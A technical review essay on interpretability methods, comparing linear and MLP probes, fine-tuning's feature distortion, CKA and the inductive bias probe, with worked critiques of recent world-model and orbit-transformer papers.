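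U(s) is the uncertainty (entropy) about s before seeing the activations h, and U(s | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. No probe's average cross-entropy loss can be lower than U(s | h), so every probe underestimates the information h carries about s, apart from sampling error, and the best-performing probe comes closest. On this view, deliberately choosing a weak probe only makes the estimate worse.

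The same reasoning applies when s is a force and the probe is scored by squared error. The best possible probe outputs the average value of s for each h, and its R² is the share of the variance in s that the activations determine. The R² of any real probe on fresh data from the same distribution is a lower bound on that share.

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs baselines, but they object that control tasks look little like natural language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag everywhere. The best solution to a control task is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unfamiliar words. They propose keeping the real labels and changing the representation instead, a comparison they call a control function.

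*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) partly reconciles the two camps. It defends Hewitt and Liang's claim that a high score can come from a rich representation or from a probe that learns the task. In its experiments on English, French and Spanish, choosing probes by selectivity or by the control function gave largely the same results, and it recommends either over accuracy alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) scores a probe by the length of the code it allows for the labels, which accounts for both accuracy and the effort needed to reach it.

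Pimentel and colleagues want to know what information the representation has kept, while Hewitt and Liang want to know how much of a score reflects the representation and how much reflects the probe. In the example above, the coordinates determine 1/r² exactly, so by Pimentel and colleagues' standard they contain complete information about the force. The same is true of the model's input. Processing cannot add information about the force that the positions lack, so mutual information cannot distinguish a model that has learned the law of gravity from a file of coordinates. A simple probe is better suited to showing that a model has learned a law, because that requires evidence that the model did some of the computation. The strongest available probe is the right choice for showing that a model has lost information. Both groups accept the point in Belinkov's review that a probe's score means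 little without a comparison.

### What a linear probe misses

Angles are a common problem for linear probes. A network might store an angle θ as cos θ and sin θ, a sensible code because it has no jump between 359° and 0°. A linear probe can recover the sine and cosine perfectly, but not the angle. If θ is uniform between −180° and 180°, the best linear probe's predictions have a correlation of only 0.78 with θ, even though the sine and cosine together determine θ exactly.

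A linear probe can fail to recover the product of two quantities even when the activations contain both. If the quantities a and b are independent and each is uniform between −1 and 1, the best linear probe for ab has an R² of zero. If both lie between 0 and 1 instead, the R² is 0.86, because a plane fits the product fairly well on that range. The linear score therefore depends on the range of the data as well as on how the activations encode the quantities.

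In an entangled code, the meaning of one activation depends on others. For example, a model could store a planet's speed as a positive number for clockwise orbits and a negative number for anticlockwise ones. In a linear probe for speed, the two cases would cancel. An MLP probe could undo the sign if the activations also contained the direction of the orbit. Internò and colleagues acknowledge that entangled codes limit linear probes.

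### The linear–MLP gap in recent world models

Several 2026 papers fit both kinds of probe and interpret the difference between the scores. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a JEPA to predict the representation of the next video frame from the current frame and an action. In one test environment, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a plane. For the block's angle, the linear probe's correlation was 0.902, which leaves about 19% of the variance unexplained, and the MLP probe's was 0.990, which leaves about 2%. For PLDM, an earlier model of the same family, the correlations were 0.745 and 0.972. The gap between the probes resembles the one in the sine-and-cosine example, although the angles in Push-T need not be uniformly distributed.

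Gao and Xu (2026), in *Fast LeWorldModel*, modified LeWorldModel to predict several steps ahead at once. The linear probe recovered the block's angle less well from their model than from the original (0.828 against 0.902), but the MLP probe recovered it slightly better (0.995 against 0.990). They take the linear probe to measure how directly accessible the angle is, and the MLP probe to measure whether the model has retained it. They conclude that predicting several steps ahead made the model preserve finer physical detail. But each MLP score is only a lower bound on how much the model retained, so a small difference between the scores does not show that one model retained more. Both models succeeded in 96% of Push-T planning tasks in the main comparison, so encoding the angle less linearly did not visibly hurt planning.

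| Model and quantity | Measure | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, block angle | Correlation | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| PLDM, block angle | Correlation | 0.745 | 0.972 |
| Fast LeWorldModel, block angle | Correlation | 0.828 | 0.995 |
| LeWorldModel, position of a controlled ball | Correlation | 0.159 | 0.058 |
| Driving model, starting speed | R² | 0.941 | 0.977 |
| Driving model, time remaining after a lane change | R² | 0.111 | 0.658 |

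*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* tests LeWorldModel in an environment where one ball bounces around by itself and another moves only when an agent acts on it. The model encoded the first ball almost perfectly but failed to encode the second. An MLP probe with 256 hidden units and 50,000 training examples did no better than the linear probe. When both probes fail like this, the representation probably lacks the information, so extra probe capacity doesn't help. Planning also failed, with a success rate of 1.1% over four steps. After the paper added a training signal that required the representation to encode the objects' positions, both probe correlations rose above 0.99 and planning success rose to 92.4%.

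The paper's claim of a better but more entangled code for position in the Two-Room environment does not match its results, in which both probes improved. The linear probe's squared error fell from 0.00379 to 0.00259 and the MLP probe's from 0.00018 to 0.00012. Push-T is a better example of a changed code, because the linear probe's error for the full state fell by almost half, from 0.057 to 0.030, while the MLP probe's barely changed, from 0.0055 to 0.0058. The added signal seems to have made existing information easier for a linear probe to read.

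### A null test and its limits

The widest gaps between linear and MLP probes come from Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026), in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*. Their model compresses each of about 44,600 recorded highway manoeuvres into ten numbers and reconstructs the manoeuvre from them. They probed these numbers for 12 physical quantities. A linear probe recovered starting and final speeds and positions with an R² of at least 0.94. For the durations of a manoeuvre's three phases, the linear probe's R² was between 0.07 and 0.11, and the MLP probe's was between 0.46 and 0.66.

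Mammen and colleagues also fitted the same probes to random vectors. Every R² was between −0.016 and 0.000, and they conclude that the procedure does not inflate scores. The test does rule out a probe scoring well on fresh data without any relevant input, but it cannot show that the model computed the durations. Random vectors contain no information from which to compute durations, so even a probe that did all of the computation itself would score near zero on them. In the coordinates example, an MLP probe would pass this null test even though only the probe had computed a force.

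Durations are a plausible case of this. Mammen and colleagues define the active phase of a lane change as the time between the car completing 5% and 95% of its sideways movement. If the ten numbers describe the shape of the path, an MLP probe can estimate when the path crosses those thresholds, whether or not the model represents durations. Mammen and colleagues themselves suggest that the model encodes continuous motion rather than the three phases.

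Mammen and colleagues also fitted linear probes to each layer of the part of the model that reconstructs the manoeuvre. For the time remaining after the lane change, R² rose from 0.111 on the ten numbers to 0.645 on the first layer, close to the MLP probe's 0.658. This layer consists of thousands of ReLU units applied to the ten numbers, so a linear probe on it has the same form as an MLP probe on the ten numbers, except that the hidden weights come from the model. For all 12 quantities, the linear score on this layer is within 0.03 of the MLP score on the ten numbers. The higher R² is therefore not good evidence that the layer computes durations. A wide layer with random weights might do nearly as well, but they do not report that comparison.

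Deeper in the network, the linear probe's R² for starting speed fell below zero and then recovered to 0.98 near the output. Mammen and colleagues infer that the middle layers encode the speed nonlinearly. This seems inconsistent with another of their results, in which a linear probe recovered the entire trajectory from every layer with an R² of at least 0.99. Starting speed is the first speed in the trajectory, so a linear probe that recovers the trajectory should also recover the starting speed. The negative scores may come from poorly fitted probes rather than from a nonlinear encoding.

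### Layer by layer through the orbit model

Internò and colleagues fitted a linear probe and an MLP probe to each block of the orbit transformer and tested how well they predicted gravitational force out of distribution. In the early blocks, the MLP probe did better. The linear probe improved with depth and had caught up by the tenth block, where its correlation peaked at about 0.91. At that block, the MLP probe had a slightly lower correlation but also a slightly lower percentage error. An MLP probe can represent any linear map, so its lower correlation must come from imperfect fitting or from the change of distribution.

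They interpret this as the network representing the force in an entangled form at first and in a linear form later. The later part has some support, because if a linear probe recovers the force at the tenth block, earlier blocks have probably done most of the nonlinear computation. The claim about the early blocks is weaker, because those blocks receive the planet's coordinates as input, and an MLP probe can compute a force from coordinates. We would expect the MLP probe to outperform the linear probe there whether the force was entangled or the network had not yet computed any force.

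Even the improvement with depth needs a control. As in the driving model, stacking nonlinear layers gives a linear probe more functions of the input to combine, even if the network is untrained. Probing an untrained transformer of the same size, block by block, would show how much of the improvement comes from training. Internò and colleagues compare their probe with a linear probe on the raw input, but not with one on an untrained network.

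### Is an MLP probe invasive?

Internò and colleagues list MLP probes among the "destructive interventions" that overwrite a model's representation. This is wrong for MLP probes, because the model stays frozen. A linear probe fitted after an MLP probe would give exactly the same result as one fitted before it. Their evidence for overwriting, such as changed weights and drifting activations, comes from full fine-tuning.

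Internò and colleagues' objection to the MLP probe's capacity is sound, but capacity is a matter of degree. Their time-dependent linear probe has some of the same problem, and the driving model shows how a linear probe on a wide layer can behave like an MLP probe. An MLP probe leaves the representation intact, so researchers can run further tests of whether the probe did the computation. The most direct test would be to fit the same MLP to the raw coordinates. If it predicted the force as well from these as from the model's activations, its score would not be evidence that the model had computed anything. Internò and colleagues do not report this test.

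## What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Unlike an MLP probe, fine-tuning changes the model itself, and Internò and colleagues argue that this is why the fine-tuned orbit model got the force wrong. They rely partly on earlier research on image classifiers that explains how fine-tuning can damage good features. That mechanism is well supported, but the evidence that it erased what the orbit model had learned about physics is much weaker.

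### Feature distortion

To fine-tune a model on a new task, researchers usually replace its output layer with a new linear map, called the head, whose weights start at random. They then train the head and the rest of the model together. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that a model fine-tuned this way can do worse on unfamiliar data than a linear probe on the original, frozen model, and attributed this to feature distortion.

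For example, suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes a single feature, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, which the head multiplies by a number v. The correct output on the new task is 3x₁ + 4x₂. This is five times the feature, so a head with v = 5 solves the task without any change to the feature. But the only training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, with a correct output of 3.

A linear probe adjusts only v. The fit requires 0.6v = 3, so v = 5, which is also correct for inputs the probe wasn't trained on.

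Full fine-tuning adjusts the feature as well as the head. Suppose the head starts at 1, so the output is 0.6 and the error is 2.4. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the squared error. That effect is 2 × 2.4 × 1 = 4.8 for the first feature weight and 2 × 2.4 × 0.6 = 2.88 for the head. It is zero for the second feature weight because x₂ is zero. If the steps are very small, the square of the head minus the square of the first feature weight stays at 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Training ends when the product of these two weights is 3, with the first feature weight at 1.64 and the head at 1.83.

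| | Feature weights | Head | Output for (1, 0); correct: 3 | Output for (0, 1); correct: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 and 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Linear probe | 0.6 and 0.8 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.64 and 0.8 | 1.83 | 3 | 1.46 |

The fine-tuned model fits its training data perfectly and is badly wrong about x₂. The model could fit the data without its head reaching 5 because the feature weight also grew, but that growth helps only with x₁. Stopping early would not help, since the output for (0, 1) climbs from 0.8 to 1.46 during training and never gets closer to 4. If the head had started at −1, the final output for (0, 1) would have been −1.46, which has the wrong sign.

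The same thing happens with many inputs and features. Let the rows of X be the training inputs, Y the correct outputs, B the matrix that computes the features and v the head, now a vector. The gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

−2v(Y − XBᵀv)ᵀX.

If a direction u is absent from the training data X, then Xu = 0, so training does not change the features along u. The head, however, adapts to the features that did change. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the original features are perfect and the head starts at random, a fine-tuned two-layer linear network has some error on new directions throughout training, while a linear probe has none. The proof assumes that the training data omit enough directions and that the features do not align exactly with the directions the data cover.

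### Evidence from image classifiers

Kumar and colleagues also tested deep networks on images, training on six datasets and testing on ten others that differed from the training data. In DomainNet, for example, the training images are sketches and the test images are photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object. As a remedy, they propose fitting the head first, as a linear probe, and then fine-tuning the whole model. In the small example, fine-tuning would start with the head at 5 and zero error, so it would change nothing.

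| Accuracy (%) | In-distribution, average | Out-of-distribution, average | DomainNet, out-of-distribution | CIFAR-10.1, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Fine-tuning scored lower than the linear probe on eight of the ten shifted test sets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose makers had tried to copy the original datasets closely. Fine-tuning also did better than the linear probe when the pretrained features were worse. With an older pretrained network, it scored 71% on unfamiliar kinds of animal, and the linear probe scored 66%. So the theory is only that fine-tuning tends to be harmful when the features are good and the new data are very different.

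The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the accuracy figures. On the animal images, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar examples by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar ones by 0.0167. The familiar features moved farther, as predicted, but the unfamiliar ones still moved 89% as far. In a deep network, nearly every input passes through weights that training has changed, so no features stay fixed as they do in the linear example. Fitting the head first made both movements nearly 20 times smaller, which is better evidence that the random head causes most of the disturbance.

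Recent work has mostly confirmed that distortion occurs but qualified the remedy. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, studied organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data and then each fine-tune it on their own. Accuracy on the other organisations' data fell as fine-tuning continued. Lower learning rates, sparser updates and a penalty for moving away from the original weights did not prevent this. Fitting the head first gave the best balance across seven datasets. *FACT* (2026), which is about choosing examples for fine-tuning, uses the same gradient argument to recommend linear probing in most such cases, but acknowledges that the linear analysis is a simplification.

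However, *Exploiting Layer Normalization Fine-tuning in Visual Transformer Foundation Models for Classification* (2025) reports that fitting the head first is generally ineffective for vision transformers, because full fine-tuning on scarce data often makes them worse anyway. This is relevant to the orbit model because it is also a transformer, and Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on little data.

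Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, describe a case where the remedy falls short in theory too. Their pretrained network has all but one of the features the new task requires. A head fitted to the existing features gives them the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one, so full fine-tuning again starts from a poor head and does not reach zero test error. They prove that training the head much faster than the hidden layer avoids the problem, at least for Gaussian inputs and orthogonal features. The network then keeps its old features and learns the new one, and the number of examples it needs does not grow with the number of old features. The same number of examples is not enough for a network that starts from random weights.

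This last result makes a *good* fine-tuning score harder to interpret. In Boursier and Flammarion's setting, pretraining makes it possible to learn from few examples, yet the pretrained network lacks the feature in question. A model that learns to predict force from very few examples therefore may not have encoded force before fine-tuning.

For the orbit model, the research on distortion mainly supports Internò and colleagues. If the frozen model encodes force as well as their linear probe suggests, a fine-tuned copy could still fail on unfamiliar solar systems, as many of the image classifiers did on unfamiliar images. But Internò and colleagues do not report trying the remedy, although their linear probe could have served as the starting head. If fine-tuning from that head had preserved the probe's accuracy, that would have been strong evidence that distortion caused the failure.

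### Last-layer retraining

Another way to avoid distortion is to keep the features fixed and retrain only the head. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) applies this method to classifiers that had learned to rely on misleading cues. In one dataset, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A network trained on these images was 98.1% accurate on average, but only 74.9% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

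They then replaced the network's head with a new one, fitted to the same features using a small set of images in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%. The network had already encoded the bird, but its old head had given too much weight to the background.

In a more extreme test, each image had a simple digit in its top half and a harder object in its bottom half, and the two always agreed during training. When they disagreed, the network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy in the worst group was 0%. A new head could still recover the object with high accuracy for two of the three kinds of harder object, but not for the hardest kind, photographs of cars and trucks. A model's output can therefore be a useless guide to what its features contain, as Internò and colleagues argue more generally about fine-tuned models.

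Last-layer retraining in this form is a linear probe. Kirichenko and colleagues describe it as amounting to logistic regression, the standard linear method for predicting categories. It differs from PhyIP only in that it reads the final layer and predicts a category instead of a quantity. It cannot distort the features the model has learned, because it retrains only the last layer.

Internò and colleagues cite this paper for their own last-layer fine-tuning, but they classify the method as invasive and never say which layers they unfreeze. On orbits, its correlation with the true force was 0.65, against 0.91 for PhyIP. If they trained only a linear head, the features were the same as in the original model, so the lower score must have another cause. It could be the choice of layer, since PhyIP uses the tenth block rather than the last, or the fitting method, since they used ridge regression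 for the probe and gradual training for the other methods. If they also unfroze a transformer block, they did change the model, but they weren't using the cited paper's method. Without knowing which layers they trained, we can't take the result as evidence that slight adaptation damages the model slightly.

### How far the orbit model drifted

Internò and colleagues did examine the inside of the fully fine-tuned orbit model. They first measured how much the weights in each part of the network had changed:

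δ = ‖θ′ − θ‖ / ‖θ‖,

where θ and θ′ are the weights before and after fine-tuning and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. In the first five blocks, δ was below 0.02. In the sixth to eleventh it rose to about 0.10, mostly in the matrices that produce each block's output. They infer that fine-tuning overwrote the model's "high-level physics engine". But the location of a change does not reveal what the changed weights had computed.

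They next compared the activations of the two models on the same trajectories, using a measure called linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it as a way to compare networks. Let X and Y hold the activations of the two models, with one row for each input and one column for each activation, and subtract from each column its mean. Then

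CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The numerator is the sum of the squared covariances between every activation in one model and every activation in the other, and the denominator rescales this sum to lie between 0 and 1. CKA is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly scaled copy of the other, and 0 if no activation in one model correlates with any in the other.

In the orbit model, CKA stayed close to 1 in the early blocks but fell below 0.2 in the deep blocks that had changed most, so the representations there had drifted a lot.

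These measurements can't confirm that feature distortion was the cause. Kumar and colleagues' theory predicts that features change more for inputs like the fine-tuning data than for others, but Internò and colleagues measured drift only on out-of-distribution trajectories. Drift also depends on how aggressively one trains. Internò and colleagues list one learning rate for adaptation, 0.001, whereas Kumar and colleagues tried six for most datasets and chose the one with the highest accuracy on held-out data.

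Their last measurement concerns particular quantities. In each layer they took the fifth of the neurons whose weights had changed most, and found the one whose activation correlated best with, say, the planet's speed. They did this before and after fine-tuning and subtracted:

Δρ = max |corr(h′ⱼ, s)| − max |corr(hⱼ, s)|,

where s is the quantity, hⱼ and h′ⱼ are the activations of neuron j before and after, and each maximum runs over the selected neurons. For speed and for distance from the star ("radius"), the best correlation fell by about 0.15. For mass it did not change.

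### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

None of the measurements is strong enough to show that fine-tuning "specifically erased" the encoding of radius. Internò and colleagues conclude that it did, and that the fine-tuned model therefore could not express an inverse-square law.

A fall of 0.15 is a modest decline in a correlation. It also concerns single neurons, although the figure caption calls it a change in "linear decodability". A linear probe can recover a quantity that no single neuron tracks well. Suppose one neuron encodes speed exactly and another encodes an unrelated quantity with the same variance. If fine-tuning rotates this pair by 32 degrees, the best single-neuron correlation with speed falls from 1 to 0.85, but a linear probe still recovers speed exactly. The evidence is weaker still because it covers only the most altered fifth of neurons, and the information could have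 remained in the other four fifths or moved there.

CKA doesn't measure linear decodability either. A linear probe can undo any invertible linear transformation of the activations, but Kornblith and colleagues deliberately designed CKA so that such a transformation can change it. Suppose a layer has ten uncorrelated features of equal variance, and the fine-tuned copy keeps all ten but adds an unrelated one with four times their standard deviation. CKA is then √10 / √(10 + 4⁴), or about 0.19, which is as low as in the orbit model, even though a linear probe can still decode all ten original features. Fine-tuning on a new task could plausibly change a layer in this way.

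Other papers have documented the same weakness. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA can approach zero even for two networks that compute the same function. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026), which uses CKA to compare language models, warns against treating it as a direct proxy for linear separability.

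*POUR* (2025) proves that mildly uneven stretching of the features barely affects CKA, so a value below 0.2 still means that the geometry changed a great deal. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA measures how well the best linear readouts from two representations agree, on average over many possible tasks. This average can be low even if the readouts for speed and radius still agree.

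Internò and colleagues' two-dimensional maps are weaker evidence. They used a program called PaCMAP to reduce each model's activations on 50,000 data points from 768 dimensions to two. When they coloured the points by force, the original model's map had an orderly gradient and the fine-tuned model's did not. But they fitted the two maps separately, so positions in one can't be compared with positions in the other. A gradient can also disappear from a two-dimensional map but remain in the 768-dimensional activations, especially if a new, unrelated feature now dominates the distances between points.

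The paper's own results also provide direct evidence against erasure. The first five blocks hardly changed, in weights or in activations, so whatever they encoded about the planet's distance from its star should still be there. Each block of a transformer adds its output to its input, so this information can reach the later blocks unless something cancels it. The fine-tuned model may have failed to *use* the distance correctly, as the bird classifier failed to use the bird, but that doesn't mean it was unable to express a law that depends on distance.

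They attribute the erasure to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star has the same mass, but this explanation is puzzling too. If the star's mass never varies, it is the one quantity the model could safely ignore, while distance still matters. Yet they found that the correlation fell for distance and did not change for mass. If "mass" here means the planet's mass, the lack of change may be trivial, since the positions carry almost no information about it and the correlation was probably low to begin with.

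One could settle most of this simply by fitting a new linear probe for speed, radius or force to the fine-tuned model's activations and comparing it with the probe on the original model. Internò and colleagues do not report such a test. One could also use linear regression to predict the original activations from the new ones, a method Kornblith and colleagues describe alongside CKA. If the regression explained nearly all the variance, little of what a linear probe could read from the original model would be missing from the fine-tuned one. This regression needs many more inputs than activations, but 50,000 inputs would be ample for 768 activations.

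### The original model survives

Internò and colleagues compare fine-tuning to the observer effect in physics, in which a measurement disturbs the thing measured. The comparison is misleading in one respect, because a physicist cannot go back to the undisturbed particle, while fine-tuning changes only a copy of the model's weights. Researchers can still probe the original weights or fine-tune them again.

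Fine-tuning changes the deep blocks, so the fine-tuned copy is poor evidence about whether the original model encoded force, whether or not anything was erased. By contrast, Vafa and colleagues' inductive bias probe is meant to measure how the model extrapolates from new data, so the changes from fine-tuning are part of the result.

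## The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues presented the inductive bias probe at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They fine-tune copies of a model on many small, invented datasets and look for a pattern in what the copies predict for inputs the datasets don't cover. They do not use fine-tuning to find out what the model already encodes.

### What extrapolation reveals

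A learner with 100 examples has to guess the output for every other input. Countless functions fit the examples equally well, so the examples alone can't determine the guess. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem shows that, averaged over every function that could have produced the data, no learning method does better than any other on unseen inputs. A method that does well on some functions must therefore do badly on others. A method's inductive bias is the set of functions it tends to choose when data are scarce.

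A physical theory also favours some functions over others. In Newtonian mechanics, anything one might want to predict about an orbit depends only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A model that had learned this should favour functions of those quantities when fine-tuned on a new task. In a thread announcing the paper, Vafa (2025) summarised the idea as "Predictions apply to one task. World models generalize to many". (A world model, in this sense, is the structure that generates the data.)

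Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning method that takes a dataset D and returns a prediction function m_D. Besides the trained weights, the method includes the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), the learning rate and the number of training steps, all of which help determine m_D.

### Scoring a model with a finite number of states

The researcher must first postulate a set of possible states and a rule φ that assigns one of them to every input x. In a board game, x could be the list of moves so far and φ(x) the resulting board. A dataset is consistent with the postulated states and rule if every output y depends only on the state, so that y = g(φ(x)) for some function g.

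In the simplest version of the test, there are finitely many states and every output is 0 or 1. For each synthetic dataset, the researcher assigns 0 or 1 to each state at random, labels 100 inputs accordingly and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on them. Accuracy is not a suitable score, because a state that does not occur among the 100 examples has no correct output. Vafa and colleagues instead compare the model's predictions with one another. Two inputs in the same state should receive the same prediction, whatever it is, and two inputs in different states should often receive different ones. This gives two scores, the inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) and towards distinguishing state (D-IB):

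R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)),

where the probabilities run over datasets and pairs of inputs.

One of their tasks, the lattice, involves a walker on a line of numbered positions. The walker starts at position 1, and each token moves it right, moves it left or leaves it in place. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, while "right, right" and "right, stay, right" both end at position 3. Suppose four fine-tuned copies make these predictions:

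| Copy | right (position 2) | right, right, left (position 2) | right, right (position 3) | right, stay, right (position 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two pairs of inputs are in the same state, which gives eight comparisons across the four copies. The predictions agree in seven, so R-IB is 0.875. Four pairs are in different states, which gives 16 comparisons. The predictions agree in ten, so D-IB is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. Both scores are necessary because a model that always predicted 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero.

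Even an ideal learner has a D-IB of 0.5, because two states receive the same random output half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. They do not give the formula, but 2 × R-IB − 1 and 2 × D-IB would do this, and would make both scores in the example 0.75.

### Scoring a model with continuous states

Two planets are almost never in exactly the same state, so for orbits the test has to measure how similar two predictions are. Vafa and colleagues define the extrapolative predictability of two inputs as

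I(x, x′) = −min_h E_D[ℓ(h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′))],

where E_D is the average over the synthetic datasets, ℓ measures error and h is a function, from some allowed family, that predicts one output from the other. For orbits they allow only h(y) = y and use squared error. I is then minus the average squared difference between the two predictions, and higher values mean more similar predictions.

They judge the size of that difference against an oracle, a learner that receives the true state and fits an admissible function of it to the same datasets. Suppose the outputs are y = w · φ(x), with the weights w drawn independently from a standard normal distribution for each dataset. A linear oracle can recover w from 100 examples, so its predictions for two inputs differ by w · (φ(x) − φ(x′)). The mean square of this difference over w is ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖², the squared distance between the two states.

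Vafa and colleagues present the result as a calibration curve. They group pairs of inputs by the distance between the oracle's predictions, then plot the average distance between the model's predictions for each group. If the model extrapolates as the oracle does, the curve follows the 45-degree line. If the model ignores its input, the curve is flat at zero, and if its predictions vary for reasons unrelated to the state, the curve is flat but above zero.

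### The orbit model

The training data for the orbit transformer consist of 10 million simulated solar systems, each with a star and one to ten planets. Each sequence lists 1,000 positions, planet by planet and moment by moment. The moments are a week apart in half of the sequences and six months apart in the other half, and a token at the start of each sequence marks the interval. Each position has two coordinates, so the data total 20 billion tokens. Vafa and colleagues trained the 109-million-parameter model on this data for 25 epochs.

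The model has an R² above 0.9999 and also forecasts well over longer periods, when it has to use its own predictions as input. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error is still about 1,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet has not moved.

For the inductive bias probe, they created 100 datasets of 100 examples and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each. Every example came from a different sequence, and its output was a linear function of the six numbers that make up the state. For each dataset, they drew 50 linear functions at random and kept the one whose outputs best preserved the ordering of distances between states. They then compared the copies' predictions on 2,000 held-out inputs with those of an oracle, either a linear map or a very small neural network.

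The model's curve did not follow the 45-degree line with either oracle. The copies made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model's inductive bias is not towards the Newtonian state.

This claim is about the state, not the law of gravity, because none of the outputs involves an inverse square or any other formula for force. A model that tracked masses, positions and velocities could pass without encoding the law.

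The result also depends on the units of the six numbers, and the paper mentions no rescaling. With distances in astronomical units and velocities in astronomical units per year, position varies far more than anything else, so the outputs would be mostly linear functions of position. The test would then largely measure whether a fine-tuned copy can output a coordinate that it receives as input, and failure would be little evidence about whether the model had learned Newton's laws. If the numbers were rescaled to vary equally, about a sixth of the variation in a random output would come from the planet's mass. That mass can barely be inferred from the positions, so no model could match the oracle exactly.

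Vafa and colleagues also tried an easier version. They trained a new transformer on 10 million two-body systems, with both masses between 0.0001 and 0.01 times the Sun's. They fine-tuned it on two labelled points from each trajectory and tested it on the rest of that trajectory, so that it could infer constants such as the masses. The curve was still far from the 45-degree line. Symbolic regression on the model's force predictions gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which, like Newton's law, falls with distance and is proportional to one of the masses.

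### Two experiments on force

The strange laws of gravity come from separate experiments, in which Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict force itself:

| | Inductive bias probe | Force vectors | Force magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems for fine-tuning | Random solar systems | The eight planets of our solar system | About 9,000 random two-body systems |
| Output | A linear function of state | Force vector, scaled within each sequence | Force magnitude, unscaled |
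| Labels | 100 in each of 100 datasets | 1% of the points in each of eight sequences | Forces in the 9,000 systems, plus two points from each of 1,000 test systems |
| Fine-tuned copies | 100 | One | One |
| Result | Calibration curve | Predicted force vectors | Formulas from symbolic regression |

In the force-vector experiment, labeling 1% of a sequence gives at most ten labels per planet. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model for 10,000 steps, tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0005, and kept the version with the lowest error on held-out data. When they plotted the predicted vectors along each orbit, many were clearly wrong.

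In the force-magnitude experiment, they also fine-tuned for 10,000 steps. For testing, they selected the 5,000 moments from the 1,000 test systems whose states most resembled states in the fine-tuning data. They then drew 1,000 points at random, ran symbolic regression on the model's predictions for them, and repeated this five times. They call each draw a galaxy. PySR, which could use sines and cosines, minimised the absolute error, ignoring errors below 0.00000001, and they kept the best-scoring formula from three runs of 100 iterations. The correct answer is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass and m₂ the star's. The search returned:

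| Galaxy | Formula for F, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. If m₁ is in solar masses, it is never more than 0.001, so the formula for galaxy 2 is nearly constant at about 0.54.

The control for this search was an oracle that received the same data and also knew the true state. It predicted the force at each test point from the two labelled points with the most similar states. Symbolic regression on these predictions recovered Newton's law in all five galaxies, so the errors in the transformer's formulas reflect errors in its force predictions.

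But the oracle's success also shows how little knowledge of physics the task requires. A nearest-neighbour method can succeed without using an inverse-square law because the test states are close to labelled ones. If the transformer had passed, this would have shown only that it could interpolate well between similar states, not that it had learned Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues go too far in interpreting the five formulas as evidence that the model constructs a different law for each galaxy. All five samples come from the same test set and a single fine-tuned model, so one prediction function produced all of the forces. If no short formula fits that function, symbolic regression can easily return a different bad formula for each random sample.

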